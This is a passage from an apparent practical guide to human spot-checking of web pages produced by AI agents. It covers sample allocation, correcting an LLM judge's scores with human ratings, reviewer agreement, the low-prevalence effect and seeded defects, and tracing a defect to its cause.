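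When outputs are divided into groups of unequal size, the number checked from each group needs to be proportional to its size. Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-5.5's answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. Most answers fell into the high-confidence groups. With 200 checked answers, taking equal numbers from each group gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points in the estimated accuracy, while taking proportional numbers gave 2.46. A plain random sample of 200 would have an error of about 2.8 points, so taking equal numbers was worse than not grouping the answers. The best possible division, which requires knowing the answers in advance, gave 2.41.

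Reviewing each group of pages in proportion to its size is a safer default than reviewing fewer of the pages on which the judge is confident, because reviewers most need to see the judge's confident mistakes. Liu and colleagues tried shifting reviews away from confident scores for 19 question-answering systems, where people had judged whether the cited evidence supported each answer. The effect on the mean squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the judge gave one group of answers nearly perfect scores, so the rule cut that group's reviews from 25 to five, although people had found only 77% of those answers supported.

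### Dividing the reviewer's time

Suppose the reviewer has ten hours a week, enough to check 200 pages. The reviewer could sensibly check 150 pages chosen at random and 50 from those the judge rates most suspicious. A random sample of 150 is about enough to turn up a defect if 2% of pages are defective, and five weeks of these samples give a usable estimate of the defect rate. The company should draw the random sample first, from all 2,000 pages including flagged ones, so that it represents the whole batch.

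The size of the targeted part should depend on how many defects the reviewer finds in it. Inspecting flagged pages, like full inspection, pays for itself when the reviewer finds defects on more than 3% of them. In the weighting example, the reviewer found defects on 8 of 100 flagged pages, which prevents $800 of damage for $300, so the company should pay for more hours and work further down the list. With Argon's ScreenProof rates, a reviewer who catches 70% of defects would find them on about 2.9% of flagged pages, so the targeted part would roughly break even.

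The random part should stay near 150 even if the targeted part changes, because only the random part can show that the judge has started to miss something. The random part hardly has to grow with output, so if the agents made more pages, nearly all the extra reviewing time could go to flagged pages.

Two separate samples suit the company better than a single weighted sample, though a single one could do both jobs with fewer reviews. Henderson and colleagues designed such a single-sample method for the IRS. It picks more returns from the higher-risk groups and weights the results. In their tests, it recovered about as much money as other methods and gave an unbiased, though less steady, estimate. Pinterest's daily samples contain tens of thousands of posts, but the company has only 200 reviews a week, so one page that stands for 32 others can double its estimate. Two separate samples are also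 easier to explain to a manager.

Reviewers can also choose the targeted part of a sample by risks other than the judge's score, such as a new template. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a weekly human review of about 300 short texts that tell users why a service recommends a title. The sample includes texts that the judge passed and texts that an automatic system revised or dropped, with extra weight on new titles. In every week of the test, the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but the reviewers still repeatedly found kinds of failure that the judge's written criteria did not cover.

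### Correcting the judge's average

The judge scores all 2,000 pages, and so far the company has used those scores only to choose pages. They can also make the final estimate more precise. The difficulty, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, is that the judge's scores alone are biased, while a small set of human ratings alone is noisy. A two-stage design combines them. Suppose the company wants the average quality of its pages on a scale from 0 to 10:

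1. The judge scores all 2,000 pages. Its average is 7.8.
2. A random number generator picks 65 pages, and a person rates them on the same scale. The person's average is 7.0.
3. The company looks up the judge's scores for the same 65 pages. Their average is 7.9, so the judge was 0.9 points too generous.
4. The company subtracts 0.9 from the judge's overall average and gets 6.9.

In general:

corrected average = judge's average on all pages + average of (person's rating − judge's score) on the reviewed pages

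The result differs slightly from the person's average of 7.0 because the formula adjusts for differences between the sample and the batch. The judge's scores averaged 7.9 for the 65 sampled pages and 7.8 for all pages, which suggests that the sample was a little better than the batch. If some pages had a higher chance of selection, the company divides each sampled page's difference by its chance of selection, adds up the results and divides by 2,000 to get the correction.

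The corrected average has no systematic error even if the judge is badly biased, because the company chose the reviewed pages at random and measured the bias on them. This assumes the person's ratings are correct. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. A common refinement multiplies the judge's scores by a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the reviewed pages. If the scores are mostly noise, the weight falls towards 0 and the result is close to the average of the person's ratings.

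Score groups and this correction largely use the same information. In Liu and colleagues' tests on the comparison datasets, a fitted correction reduced the mean squared error by 5% to 38% when the sample had no score groups. With ten groups, even the best possible linear correction reduced it by only a further 1% to 3.5%, so an operator who already samples by score group has little reason to add a correction.

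### How many reviews the judge saves

The saving depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's scores predict. It is 0 if the scores are useless and 1 if they predict every rating exactly. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* derives the number of reviews from the variance of the corrected average. Let N be the number of pages that the judge scores, n the number that a person reviews, and n* the number of reviews that would give the same precision without a judge. Then

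1 ÷ n* = (1 ÷ N) × [1 + (N ÷ n − 1) × (1 − R²)]

The 1 inside the square brackets is the uncertainty that would remain if a person rated all N pages. The rest is the price of relying on the judge for the pages nobody reviewed, and it shrinks as R² rises. Solving for n gives

n = N × (1 − R²) ÷ (N ÷ n* − R²)

For the company, N is 2,000. To match the precision of 200 human reviews it needs:

| R² | Reviews needed | Review time | Floor, however many pages the judge scores |
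|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 10 hours | 200 |
| 0.2 | 164 | 8.2 hours | 160 |
| 0.4 | 125 | 6.3 hours | 120 |
| 0.7 | 65 | 3.3 hours | 60 |

The number of reviews needed can't fall below n* × (1 − R²), which here is 200 × (1 − R²). With R² at 0.7, scoring 20,000 pages instead of 2,000 would only reduce it from 65 to 61. Once the judge has scored ten pages for each review that the company wants to match, improving the judge helps far more than scoring additional pages.

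R² may differ between groups of pages. The paper gives an example of 1,000 outputs in two groups of 500, with R² at 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. To match 200 human reviews, the best allocation takes 33 from the first group and 61 from the second, or 94 in all. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101 by the paper's formula, so the best allocation saves about seven reviews, or 21 minutes at the company's pace. Even with R² at 0.8 and 0.1, the paper finds a saving of at most 12.9% over uniform sampling. In the first example, the paper compares the best allocation with a plan that takes 150 and 45, or 195 in all. Uniform sampling is the fairer comparison, because few operators would choose a plan that puts most of its reviews where the judge is already reliable.

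### When a judge is good enough

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) presents evalstats, a free software package, and gives a rule of thumb based on simulations. An LLM judge is worth using if R² is at least 0.4. At that level, each human review counts for about one and a half. If R² is below 0.2, the company may as well discard the judge's scores and analyse the human ratings alone.

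An operator with a good judge still has to apply the correction. Arawjo had six AI models score 860 essays on four topics. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the models' average scores matched human ratings closely enough to be labeled "substantial agreement" by the usual standard. But a standard test on the models' raw scores showed a difference between topics that chance would produce only about twice in 10,000 times. Trained raters' scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference. The models had overrated essays on one topic and underrated those on another, and the corrected test showed no significant difference either. The company could make the same mistake if it used raw scores to compare two agents, since a judge may give one agent higher scores just for its style.

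For rare defects, even a judge that catches most of them can have a very low R². If the judge only flags or passes each page and the reviewer only records whether it is defective, then

R² = p × (1 − p) × (recall − false alarm rate)² ÷ [q × (1 − q)]

where p is the defect rate and q the share of pages flagged. At a 2% defect rate, Argon's ScreenProof rates give an R² of about 0.005. Its much better rates on OwlEye, the set of screens with coarser faults, give 0.04, and the company would still need 193 reviews to match 200. A judge with 70% recall would need a false alarm rate of about 1% to reach 0.4. Simple agreement hides this completely. A judge that passes every page agrees with a perfect reviewer on 98% of them and has no predictive value at all.

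The two-stage design therefore suits average quality ratings or common defects. For rare visual defects, the company should count what the reviewer finds in the random sample and use the judge mainly to choose the targeted pages.

### Correcting a defect rate with the judge's error rates

Another method takes the share of pages that the judge flags and works backwards from its recall and false alarm rate:

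defect rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false alarm rate)

With Argon's ScreenProof rates, the judge flags 18.4% of the pages, and the formula gives the correct defect rate, (18.4% − 18%) ÷ (38% − 18%) = 2%. But the company would have to estimate both error rates from human reviews. If it estimated the false alarm rate at 17% instead of 18%, the formula would give a defect rate of 6.7%, and if it estimated 19%, the formula would give minus 3%.

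Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build this uncertainty into a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a set limit. They show that the test beats direct human review only if the judge is good enough, and does worse if the judge is weak. Unlike prediction-powered inference, the method shows the operator how the judge errs. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, restrict the judge's error rates to plausible ranges when human labels are few. This adds a little bias but makes the estimate steadier. When they used groups based on the judge's confidence, the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative they tried.

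Choi and colleagues had eight models judge each other's multiple-choice answers and asked when this kind of correction would save human labels. Even under favourable assumptions, it did so for only 6 of the 56 pairs of judge and judged model, and for none on questions with pictures. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging a much weaker model. The method they tested uses human labels only to measure the judge and ignores what the labels show directly about the answers, so these results don't count against the two-stage correction. But they do show that even an accurate judge can increase the number of human labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, yet using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly.

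### When the two-stage design fails

Calculating the number of reviews requires an estimate of R², usually from a pilot, and a small pilot can easily overstate it. If a pilot of 30 pages gives an R² of 0.7, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.85. If the company plans around 0.7 and reviews 65 pages, but R² is really 0.4, those reviews give only as much precision as 106 reviews without a judge. If R² is 0.2, the equivalent is only 81. The corrected average is still unbiased, but its margin of error is wider than planned. Planning for the low end of the interval would take 114 reviews.

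An operator can also inflate R² by adjusting the judge's instructions until its scores match a set of human ratings, and then reusing those ratings for the correction. The judge will look more accurate on those pages than on the others, so the correction will be too small. Arawjo counts even informal adjustments as cheating and recommends tuning the judge on separate pages.

A correction to the judge's scores may stop working if the provider updates the judge or the operator replaces it. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of items with fixed human labels. If the judge's scores on these items change, the judge has changed. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), the right response depends on how a new judge's scores differ on such a set. If they are all higher or lower by a similar amount, the operator can adjust for it. If the items' ranking has changed, the operator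 has to score the old outputs again. If the new judge's scores no longer separate good outputs from bad ones, they are useless.

A fixed set can't reveal a change in the pages themselves. *PromptOps* (2026) shows that an unchanged judge can come to agree with people less often because the cases it scores have changed, for example when the company's agents start making a new type of page. Only fresh human reviews can detect that, so the company should calculate each week's correction from that week's random sample and score the whole batch with one version of the judge.

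Finally, there may be too few human ratings to measure the judge's error. Arawjo recommends at least 30 ratings for each group the operator wants to compare, and evalstats does not report corrected results with fewer than 15. Dividing scores into too many groups causes a similar problem. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, 100 labels spread over 40 groups left 30 groups with two labels each, and fewer groups worked better.

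Even 30 ratings are too few for rare defects. At a 2% defect rate, a random sample of 30 pages will include no defective ones more than half the time. If the judge also passes all 30, it matches the reviewer on every page, and the standard correction will treat it as perfect. The company would do better to report 30 clean pages and an upper limit of about 10% on the defect rate.

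## How to inspect a sample reliably

These estimates depend on the reviewer's verdicts, and reviewers are inconsistent. The maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of the human work their own projects had already merged. A reviewer can also look directly at a defect, such as a covered button, and not notice it. A written standard helps make verdicts more consistent, and planting defects helps measure how often reviewers miss them.

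### Sorting defects by severity

A wrong price and an uneven margin do very different amounts of harm, so the standard should show how much each defect matters. The company might use these classes:

| Class | Test | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The customer can't do what the page is for, or the page misleads them | A photograph covers the "Order" button; the price is wrong |
| Major | The customer can finish, but with trouble | Text runs off a phone screen; a link leads to the wrong page |
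| Minor | The page breaks a written rule without hindering anyone | One square button among rounded ones |
| Preference | The reviewer would have chosen differently, but no rule covers it | The colours look dull |

Reviewers classify each page by its worst defect, and the weekly report gives a separate count for each class. Preferences don't count toward the defect rate, but the company keeps a list of them because a recurring complaint may deserve a rule.

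### Why criteria change once people see outputs

People can't write the whole standard for grading outputs in advance, because they need to grade some outputs to find out what their criteria are. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) asked nine practitioners to develop automated tests for a model's outputs while grading some of those outputs as good or bad. The model had to list up to three well-known people, companies or other names from each of 100 tweets. Five practitioners wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they had not expected, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift".

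Some of this drift happens because people learn from the outputs they review. One participant noticed that the model sometimes wrote "#Nike" and sometimes "Nike", and had to decide whether a name taken from a hashtag was acceptable at all, a question few people would think of beforehand.

Other changes are harder to defend. Two participants at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns, so their standard had moved towards what the model produced. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar drift and asks how much of it is genuine and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs people saw. The company can ask whether the reason for a change has to do with customers. For example, it could drop a rule because customers don't need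 the line it requires, but not because half the pages break the rule.

One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study thought everyone should have to look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. The company's reviewer could grade 30 pages from an earlier week, write the criteria, and then regrade the same pages using the final wording. After that, the wording should change only between batches. The reviewer should regrade an old sample after each change, because otherwise the defect rate may rise or fall just because the definition of a defect changed. Regrading also removes the temptation to stick to a bad precedent, as one participant did by twice giving an output a failing grade only to be consistent with earlier grades.

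### Measuring agreement between two reviewers

Suppose two reviewers separately grade the same 150 pages and each flags six, but only three pages are on both lists. They agree on 144 pages, the three that both flagged and the 141 that both passed. That is 96%, which sounds excellent. But when defects are rare, two people who flag pages at random will also agree on nearly all of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

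kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two reviewers who each flagged 4% of pages at random would agree on 92.3% of pages (0.04² + 0.96²). Kappa adjusts the observed 96% agreement for chance, giving (0.960 − 0.923) ÷ (1 − 0.923) = 0.48, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The kappa of 0.48 reflects the reviewers' flags better than the 96% does, because they agreed on only three of the nine pages that either of them flagged.

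With so few flagged pages, kappa is very uncertain. If the two lists had shared four pages instead of three, it would have been 0.65. The company will learn more from a set of 40 pages in which about half have known or suspected defects. Afterwards, the reviewers should go through the pages on which they differed. A criterion needs better wording if they read it differently, but not if one of them overlooked something.

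Weighted kappa measures agreement on severity classes, giving partial credit when two ratings are close. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), two experienced developers rated problems in code from 1 (need not delay approval) to 3 (showstopper). They gave opposite extremes to only 5% of the problems, but their weighted kappa was just 0.315. The company should expect its own reviewers to differ about "major" and "minor" at first, even if they agree about what is critical.

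### How far trained designers disagree

Agreement is especially low on matters of taste. *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025) used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to design 400 phone screens, four for each of 100 descriptions. Twenty designers, each with at least a year of professional experience, compared the same 600 pairs and picked the better screen in each.

Two designers picked the same screen 62.4% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance (a kappa of 0.25). A 15-to-5 split among the 20 designers on every pair of screens would have produced about the same agreement (60.5%). When the designers also had to say whether the better screen was "better" or "much better", two designers gave the same answer only 38.6% of the time.

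The designers agreed most about forms (72%) and least about login flows, camera screens, media players and pages of legal terms (54% to 57%). Thirteen of them explained their choices on 106 of the most contested pairs. Some liked calm screens with few options, while others wanted more information at once. They also disagreed about light and dark colours, decorative pictures, and how prominent the main button should be.

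These results exaggerate how much designers would disagree about defects. The designers had to choose a winner even when two screens were about equally good, and three-quarters of their answers were a mild "better". They would presumably have agreed on whether a photograph covered a button, but nobody asked them that. But when one reviewer says a page looks crowded, another designer may well prefer it that way.

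The company should therefore call something an aesthetic defect only if the page breaks a written rule or the person who decides such questions has called it a defect. It could also tune a model judge to that person's taste. Peng and colleagues found that a model trained on one designer's choices predicted that designer's choices better than the same model trained on 20 times as many choices from everyone.

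### What written checks do to agreement

In *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent spends a simulated workday as an employee among colleagues played by other models. A model judge grades each run against written checks, each stating one thing the agent must or must not do. Human reviewers who applied the same checks without seeing the judge's verdicts agreed with the judge on 93.1% of the rulings (kappa 0.71) and with each other on 90.4% (kappa 0.61). After the reviewers discussed their differences, the judge matched their consensus on 97.8%.

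Barres and colleagues also gave five models 446 of the runs without the checks and asked whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of the five answered no for only 22% to 38% of the runs that the judge had failed. In one task, the agent offered an advertiser a replacement television slot before the sales manager had approved it. Each of the five models read both runs with this mistake three times, and all 30 times the answer was that the agent had done well.

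This is an imperfect test of written checks, because the models without them had to answer one broad question instead of several narrow ones, and no people graded without the checks. When those models passed a run that had failed a check, they left the failure out of their explanation in 47% of cases, described what the agent had done and approved of it in 39%, and called it a problem in only 14%. A reviewer who doesn't know a rule could easily overlook or approve a violation in the same way.

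The checks are a good model for the company's criteria. Each has a one-sentence requirement, with lists of what passes and what fails. Barres and colleagues tested them on a reference workday, which had to pass every check, and on about seven deliberately wrong versions per task, which had to fail the checks written for them. The company could write "On a phone, the customer sees the price without scrolling", accept a price under the product name, and reject one behind a "Details" button. It could then test the rule on a good page and a broken copy. Even careful wording leaves some disagreement. Reviewers and the judge agreed on 81.7% of rulings on checks about keeping confidences, compared with 93.6% on the rest.

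### What the reviewer should see, and when

The reviewer needs to see the page as customers will, and to judge it before anyone else's opinion gets in the way. A sensible order is:

1. Read the original request and the criteria.
2. Open the page in a browser at phone, tablet and desktop widths, and use it: open the menu, follow the links, fill in the order form.
3. Record a verdict.
4. Read the agent's summary, the test results and any comments from a model judge, and add whatever they bring up.

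A screenshot at one width can't show text that runs off a phone screen or a menu that won't close. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper calling for agents that work better with people, argues that agents should supply evidence people can inspect, such as visual previews, instead of relying mainly on tests.

The request matters because a page can be attractive and still not be what the customer asked for. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. People had written all the code, but some of it had a label that said AI had written it and showed the prompt. Fourteen participants used the prompt, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background. The label made participants look at the code for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code, but their eye movements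 were no more thorough. The experiment did not measure whether they found more faults, so it is unclear whether telling reviewers that an agent made the page helps.

The best evidence for delaying AI comments comes from Tufano and colleagues' main experiment. They planted 48 problems in 12 small programs, and 29 developers carried out 72 reviews. In a third of the reviews, developers started from scratch, and in another third they started from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4). Those who started from ChatGPT's review kept 89% of its points and mostly stayed on the lines it had mentioned. As a group, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for those who started from scratch.

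Developers who were given ChatGPT's review and those who weren't both found a median of 50% of the planted problems. ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of them on average, so the developers who started with one added very little. They didn't save time either, averaging 56 minutes per review against 42 for the other group, though this difference could be due to chance. A later paper, *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), calls the result "counterproductive", which is a little strong, since the developers given the automated review found as many planted problems as the others. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the automated review only after the person has finished their own.

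GPT-4 is very old, and current models would point out more of the problems to the reviewer. In the remaining third of the reviews, the developers received comments that were disguised as AI output and covered every planted problem, and they usually kept all the comments. So a reviewer who starts from a good model's comments may find more problems in total than one who works alone. But the company already has the model's comments, and pays the reviewer to find what the model missed.

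People and models notice different things. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) compared 2,000 AI-written reviews with those of human engineers. The AI reviews commented on code design 4.5 times as often as people did, but about 43% less often on correctness and about 90% less often on security. Yang and colleagues' study of instruction files for agents included 139 cases where a person and an AI had both reviewed the same AI-written file. In 109 of them, the person raised something the AI had missed. A reviewer who lets the AI's comments guide their reading is likely to lose some of this advantage.

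According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people in aviation and monitoring tasks have both followed bad advice from automated systems and overlooked problems that the systems failed to flag. Psychologists call this general tendency automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on an AI's recommendation if they had to decide before seeing it.

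An agent's own account of its work is a poor substitute for inspection. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read a detailed log of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A company that asks its reviewers which display they prefer might easily choose one that doesn't make them more accurate.

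### Why people miss rare faults

Even with clear criteria and the right view of the page, a reviewer who rarely sees a defect becomes more likely to miss one. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes the classic experiment, in which people searched pictures for a target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Later studies also found this low-prevalence effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners. If 2% of the company's pages are defective, defects are almost as rare for its reviewer as targets were in the 1% condition.

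*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found strong support for the explanation that people miss rare targets because they demand more evidence before reporting one. When targets were rare, people's threshold for saying "present" rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large shift, while their ability to tell targets from their surroundings did not change reliably. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

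The shift was larger when people were told after every picture whether they had been right. When targets are rare, they are nearly always told that there was nothing to find, so they come to expect nothing. Few reviewers of agents' work find out after every page whether they were right, so laboratory studies may overstate the effect for them.

Rarity can have the opposite effect on questions of judgement. Caruso and colleagues discuss experiments in which people sorted items along a continuous scale without feedback. As one category became rarer, people widened it to include items they would have left out earlier. A reviewer who rarely sees a badly crowded page may similarly start calling slightly busy pages crowded. The company can detect this by having the reviewer regrade, about once a month, a few borderline pages whose verdicts are already settled.

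### Whether seeded defects help

If rarity causes misses, an operator can plant some defects to make them less common. Airports already do this by projecting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in the laboratory in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. The researchers added 50 displays with feedback. For about half of the students, all of the added displays contained a T, and for the rest, half of the added displays did. The added displays helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays and hardly changed their false alarms.

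In a second experiment, 160 people looked for two targets, a T and an O. When every seeded display contained the same target, people became better at finding that target but no better at finding the other. When a target made up 20% of the seeds, seeding helped people find it only slightly. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that this happens because seeds draw people's eyes towards things that resemble them. Seeding covered buttons would therefore probably help the reviewer notice covered buttons, but not necessarily letters that touch.

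The gains were useful but moderate. In the fourth experiment, the share of targets found rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the frequently seeded target. It rose from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other target, but that increase could be due to chance. Seeds worked even when people got no feedback on them, but Becker and colleagues recommend showing people the seeds they missed. This is consistent with the meta-analysis, because feedback on a seed reminds reviewers that defects exist, whereas feedback on every page mostly confirms that the pages have no defects.

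Seeds can also make people flag more of everything. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) simulated the Australian practice, in which two people read each scan and a third settles disagreements, and compared it with using a single reader who spent the time saved on seeded cases. Seeding raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of their two experiments, the seeded method probably found more targets, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%. Readers told targets from harmless spots about equally well under both methods, so Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Most participants were students, and each experiment had only seven pairs of first readers.

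These results may differ from Becker and colleagues' because the targets differ. A T is easy to tell from an L once someone looks at it, while a fuzzy spot is easy to confuse with the background. If so, seeds should work best for plain display faults and worst for borderline questions of style.

The company can also tolerate false alarms better than a cancer clinic can, because a second look at a page costs $3 and a missed defect costs $100. But false alarms would badly inflate the estimate of the defect rate. If the reviewer wrongly flagged 5% of the sound pages in a sample of 150, there would be about seven false flags and only two real ones. A second person should therefore confirm each flag before it counts.

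### How far the laboratory results carry over

Participants in Becker and colleagues' study took about three seconds to decide that a display had no target. The company's reviewer has three minutes, can scroll back, and is looking for dozens of kinds of defects, including some that nobody has described. None of these search experiments tested people who review web pages or other work by AI agents.

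The effect of rarity itself probably carries over to some extent. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, or between tasks with and without time limits, and most of the rare-target conditions they analysed had targets in 2% to 5% of displays, a rate similar to that in the company's pages. The size of the effect is far less certain and may depend on motivation, for example. In one of Kunar and colleagues' experiments, people missed fewer cancers after reading about the medical importance of the task, so it is probably worth telling reviewers what a broken "Order" button costs.

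The case for using seeding to improve reviewers is weaker, because the benefit depends on how closely the seeds resemble real defects, and defects on web pages vary a lot. Becker and colleagues have the same doubt about airport screening, where threats come in many forms. Using seeding to measure reviewers doesn't depend on the laboratory results, since the company can count how many seeds its own reviewer finds.

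### A week of review

The reviewer has ten hours a week, enough for 200 pages. The company planned to fill these with a random sample of 150 and the 50 that the judge rates most suspicious. It can replace 20 of the suspicious pages with seeded ones and show the reviewer all 200 in random order, without saying which are which. If the 30 remaining suspicious pages are defective about as often as the flagged pages in the earlier example (8%), about one page in eight will have a defect, instead of one in 50.

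To make a seed, someone copies a real page and breaks one thing on it, preferably in a way that has happened before. Another person checks that the fault is visible. The kinds of fault should vary from week to week. The company should tell reviewers that seeds exist, but not where they are, and must exclude seeded pages from the defect rate and keep them off the live site.

Ten one-hour sessions of 20 pages each are a reasonable start, though the length is a guess. Laboratory studies often find that attention declines over time, but Kunar and colleagues cite research suggesting that it may not when people read real mammograms. The company can use the seeds to test whether its own reviewer's attention declines. After ten weeks, about 100 seeds will have appeared in the first halves of the sessions and 100 in the second halves. If the reviewer finds clearly fewer in the second halves, the sessions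 are too long.

Suppose the reviewer finds 14 of the first 20 seeds:

| Kind of seeded defect | Planted | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Covered button | 5 | 5 |
| Text cut off on a phone | 5 | 5 |
| Link to the wrong page | 5 | 3 |
| Letters that touch | 5 | 1 |
| All | 20 | 14 |

The estimated recall is 14 ÷ 20 = 70%, with an exact 95% interval of 46% to 88%. The company divides by recall to correct its defect rate, so uncertainty about recall makes the corrected rate uncertain too. If the reviewer found defects on 2% of the random pages, the corrected rate would be 2.9% at 70% recall, 2.3% at 88% and 4.4% at 46%. Chance in the random sample adds further uncertainty. If the reviewer kept finding seeds at the same rate for five weeks, they would have found 70 of 100, and the recall interval would narrow to between 60% and 79%.

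The results for each kind of defect are even less precise. Finding all five covered buttons is consistent with a true recall as low as 48%. But the reviewer found only one of the five touching pairs of letters, which is low enough to investigate. They may not have zoomed in, or may not think customers care. The 70% average also applies only to defects like the seeds, in the proportions the company planted, and the reviewer may miss more when there are no seeds to look out for.

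A second reader would catch some of what the first misses, but the evidence on how much is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which double reading reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it didn't. Chen and Howe note that when one person misses a target, the other tends to miss it too.

A full second reading of the company's random sample would cost more than it saves, even in the best case. At a 2% defect rate, the 150 pages contain an average of three defective ones, of which the first reader misses 0.9. A second reader whose misses were completely independent of the first's would find 0.63 of those, preventing $63 of damage for $450 of work. A second reading may be worthwhile for pages where one defect could cost thousands of dollars.

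A cheaper option is to give a second reader the 20 seeded pages and 20 ordinary ones once a month, which takes two hours. If each reader finds 14 of the 20 seeds and their misses are independent, they should find about 18 between them. If they find only 15 between them, they are missing mostly the same seeds, and training them on the kinds they miss, or writing a test for those kinds, would help the company more than paying for more second readings.

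## What to do when a spot check finds a defect

Suppose the reviewer opens one of the company's pages at phone width and sees a long product name overflow its box and overlap the price. Repairing that page takes a few minutes, but the same fault may be on hundreds of other pages and will keep appearing until someone removes its cause.

### Repairing the page and searching earlier ones

Before anyone repairs the page, the reviewer should save a copy and note the screen width, the customer's request, and the template, instructions and model that the agent used. The company will need the faulty copy to check whether a new test catches the defect.

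A repair can break something else, so the company should also rerun its tests on other pages that share the repaired code. *The Structural Engineer's Other Job* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a social app for live music, written mostly by AI agents. Fixes make up 24% of changes to its code, and one fix often causes a bug that needs another. For example, after a fix to how comment forms handled clicks, users could no longer open search results.

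Text overflow is easy to search for because a browser can report the widths of an element's content and its box. A short script can open old pages at phone, tablet and desktop widths and list every element whose content is wider than its box. Suppose the company runs it on the 20,000 pages produced in the last ten weeks, and it flags 260 of them. A person looks through the screenshots and finds that 52 of these pages have a row that scrolls sideways on purpose, and the other 208 have the fault.

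One three-minute review led to 208 repairs. Deming's break-even rule counts only the defect found on the inspected page, so it undervalues a review like this one.

### Finding the cause

The company has to explain both why the fault arose and why the tests missed it. The tests missed it because they opened pages only at desktop width. The fault could have come from the customer's request, the agents' instructions or a shared template.

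Comparing faulty pages with sound ones usually narrows down the cause. Suppose 190 of the 208 faulty pages use one template, which the agents used for 400 of the 20,000 pages. Nearly half of that template's pages have the fault, compared with about 0.1% of the rest, so the template is the likely cause. If the fault had appeared across all templates in the week that someone edited the instructions, the company would look at the edit. If it had appeared only where customers asked for a 90-character name inside a small badge, the problem would be the request.

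To confirm the cause, the agents can remake ten of the faulty pages with the old template and ten with a corrected one. If the fault returns on most of the first ten and none of the second, the template is the cause. If the fault appears only some of the time when an agent remakes the same page from the same template, the agent's work varies by chance, and the company needs a test that runs on every page.

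### Turning the finding into a test

The search script is already most of a test. Before finishing it, the company should write down what the customer needs, for example "At phone width, the customer can read the whole product name and the price". Agents that write tests tend to check what they have built rather than what the customer needs. In Meiklejohn's app, users could tap a button to say they were going to a concert, and the app was supposed to create a post telling their friends. The agent's test checked that the button was there but not that the post appeared, and for some shows the post was missing.

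The new test should fail on the saved faulty page and pass on the repaired one. The company should also run it on a few hundred pages the reviewer has approved, to count false alarms. In this case, the test would flag rows that scroll on purpose, so the programmer would add an exception for them. The company can close the case once it has repaired the 208 pages and the template and set the test to run on every new page at all three widths.

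### When no rule fits

Suppose the reviewer finds a page that looks crowded, and the person who decides such questions agrees that it is a defect. A programmer proposes a limit of 12 elements above the "Order" button. To test this rule, the company collects 20 pages that the same person has called crowded and 20 they have called fine. The rule flags 13 of the crowded pages and 8 of the fine ones.

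If 2% of the week's 2,000 pages were crowded, the rule would flag about 26 crowded pages and 784 fine ones, so the company should drop it. A different limit might do a little better, but a page with 15 small, well-spaced elements can look less crowded than one with eight large ones.

The reviewer also has to search by eye. Crowding is visible in a small screenshot, so the reviewer can look through 30 pages from the same template and 30 from others in a few minutes. If 9 of the first 30 look crowded and only one of the others does, the template probably needs more space. The company corrects the template, adds before-and-after pictures of the page to its style guide, and keeps "looks crowded" on the reviewer's list. It could also save the page as a training example for a critic like ProofJudge.

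To close this case, the reviewer checks 30 new pages from the corrected template. If none is crowded, the upper limit on the share of crowded pages is 10% by the rule of three, compared with the 30% found before. That is reasonable evidence of an improvement, but crowded pages may still appear.

### When to tighten or relax inspection

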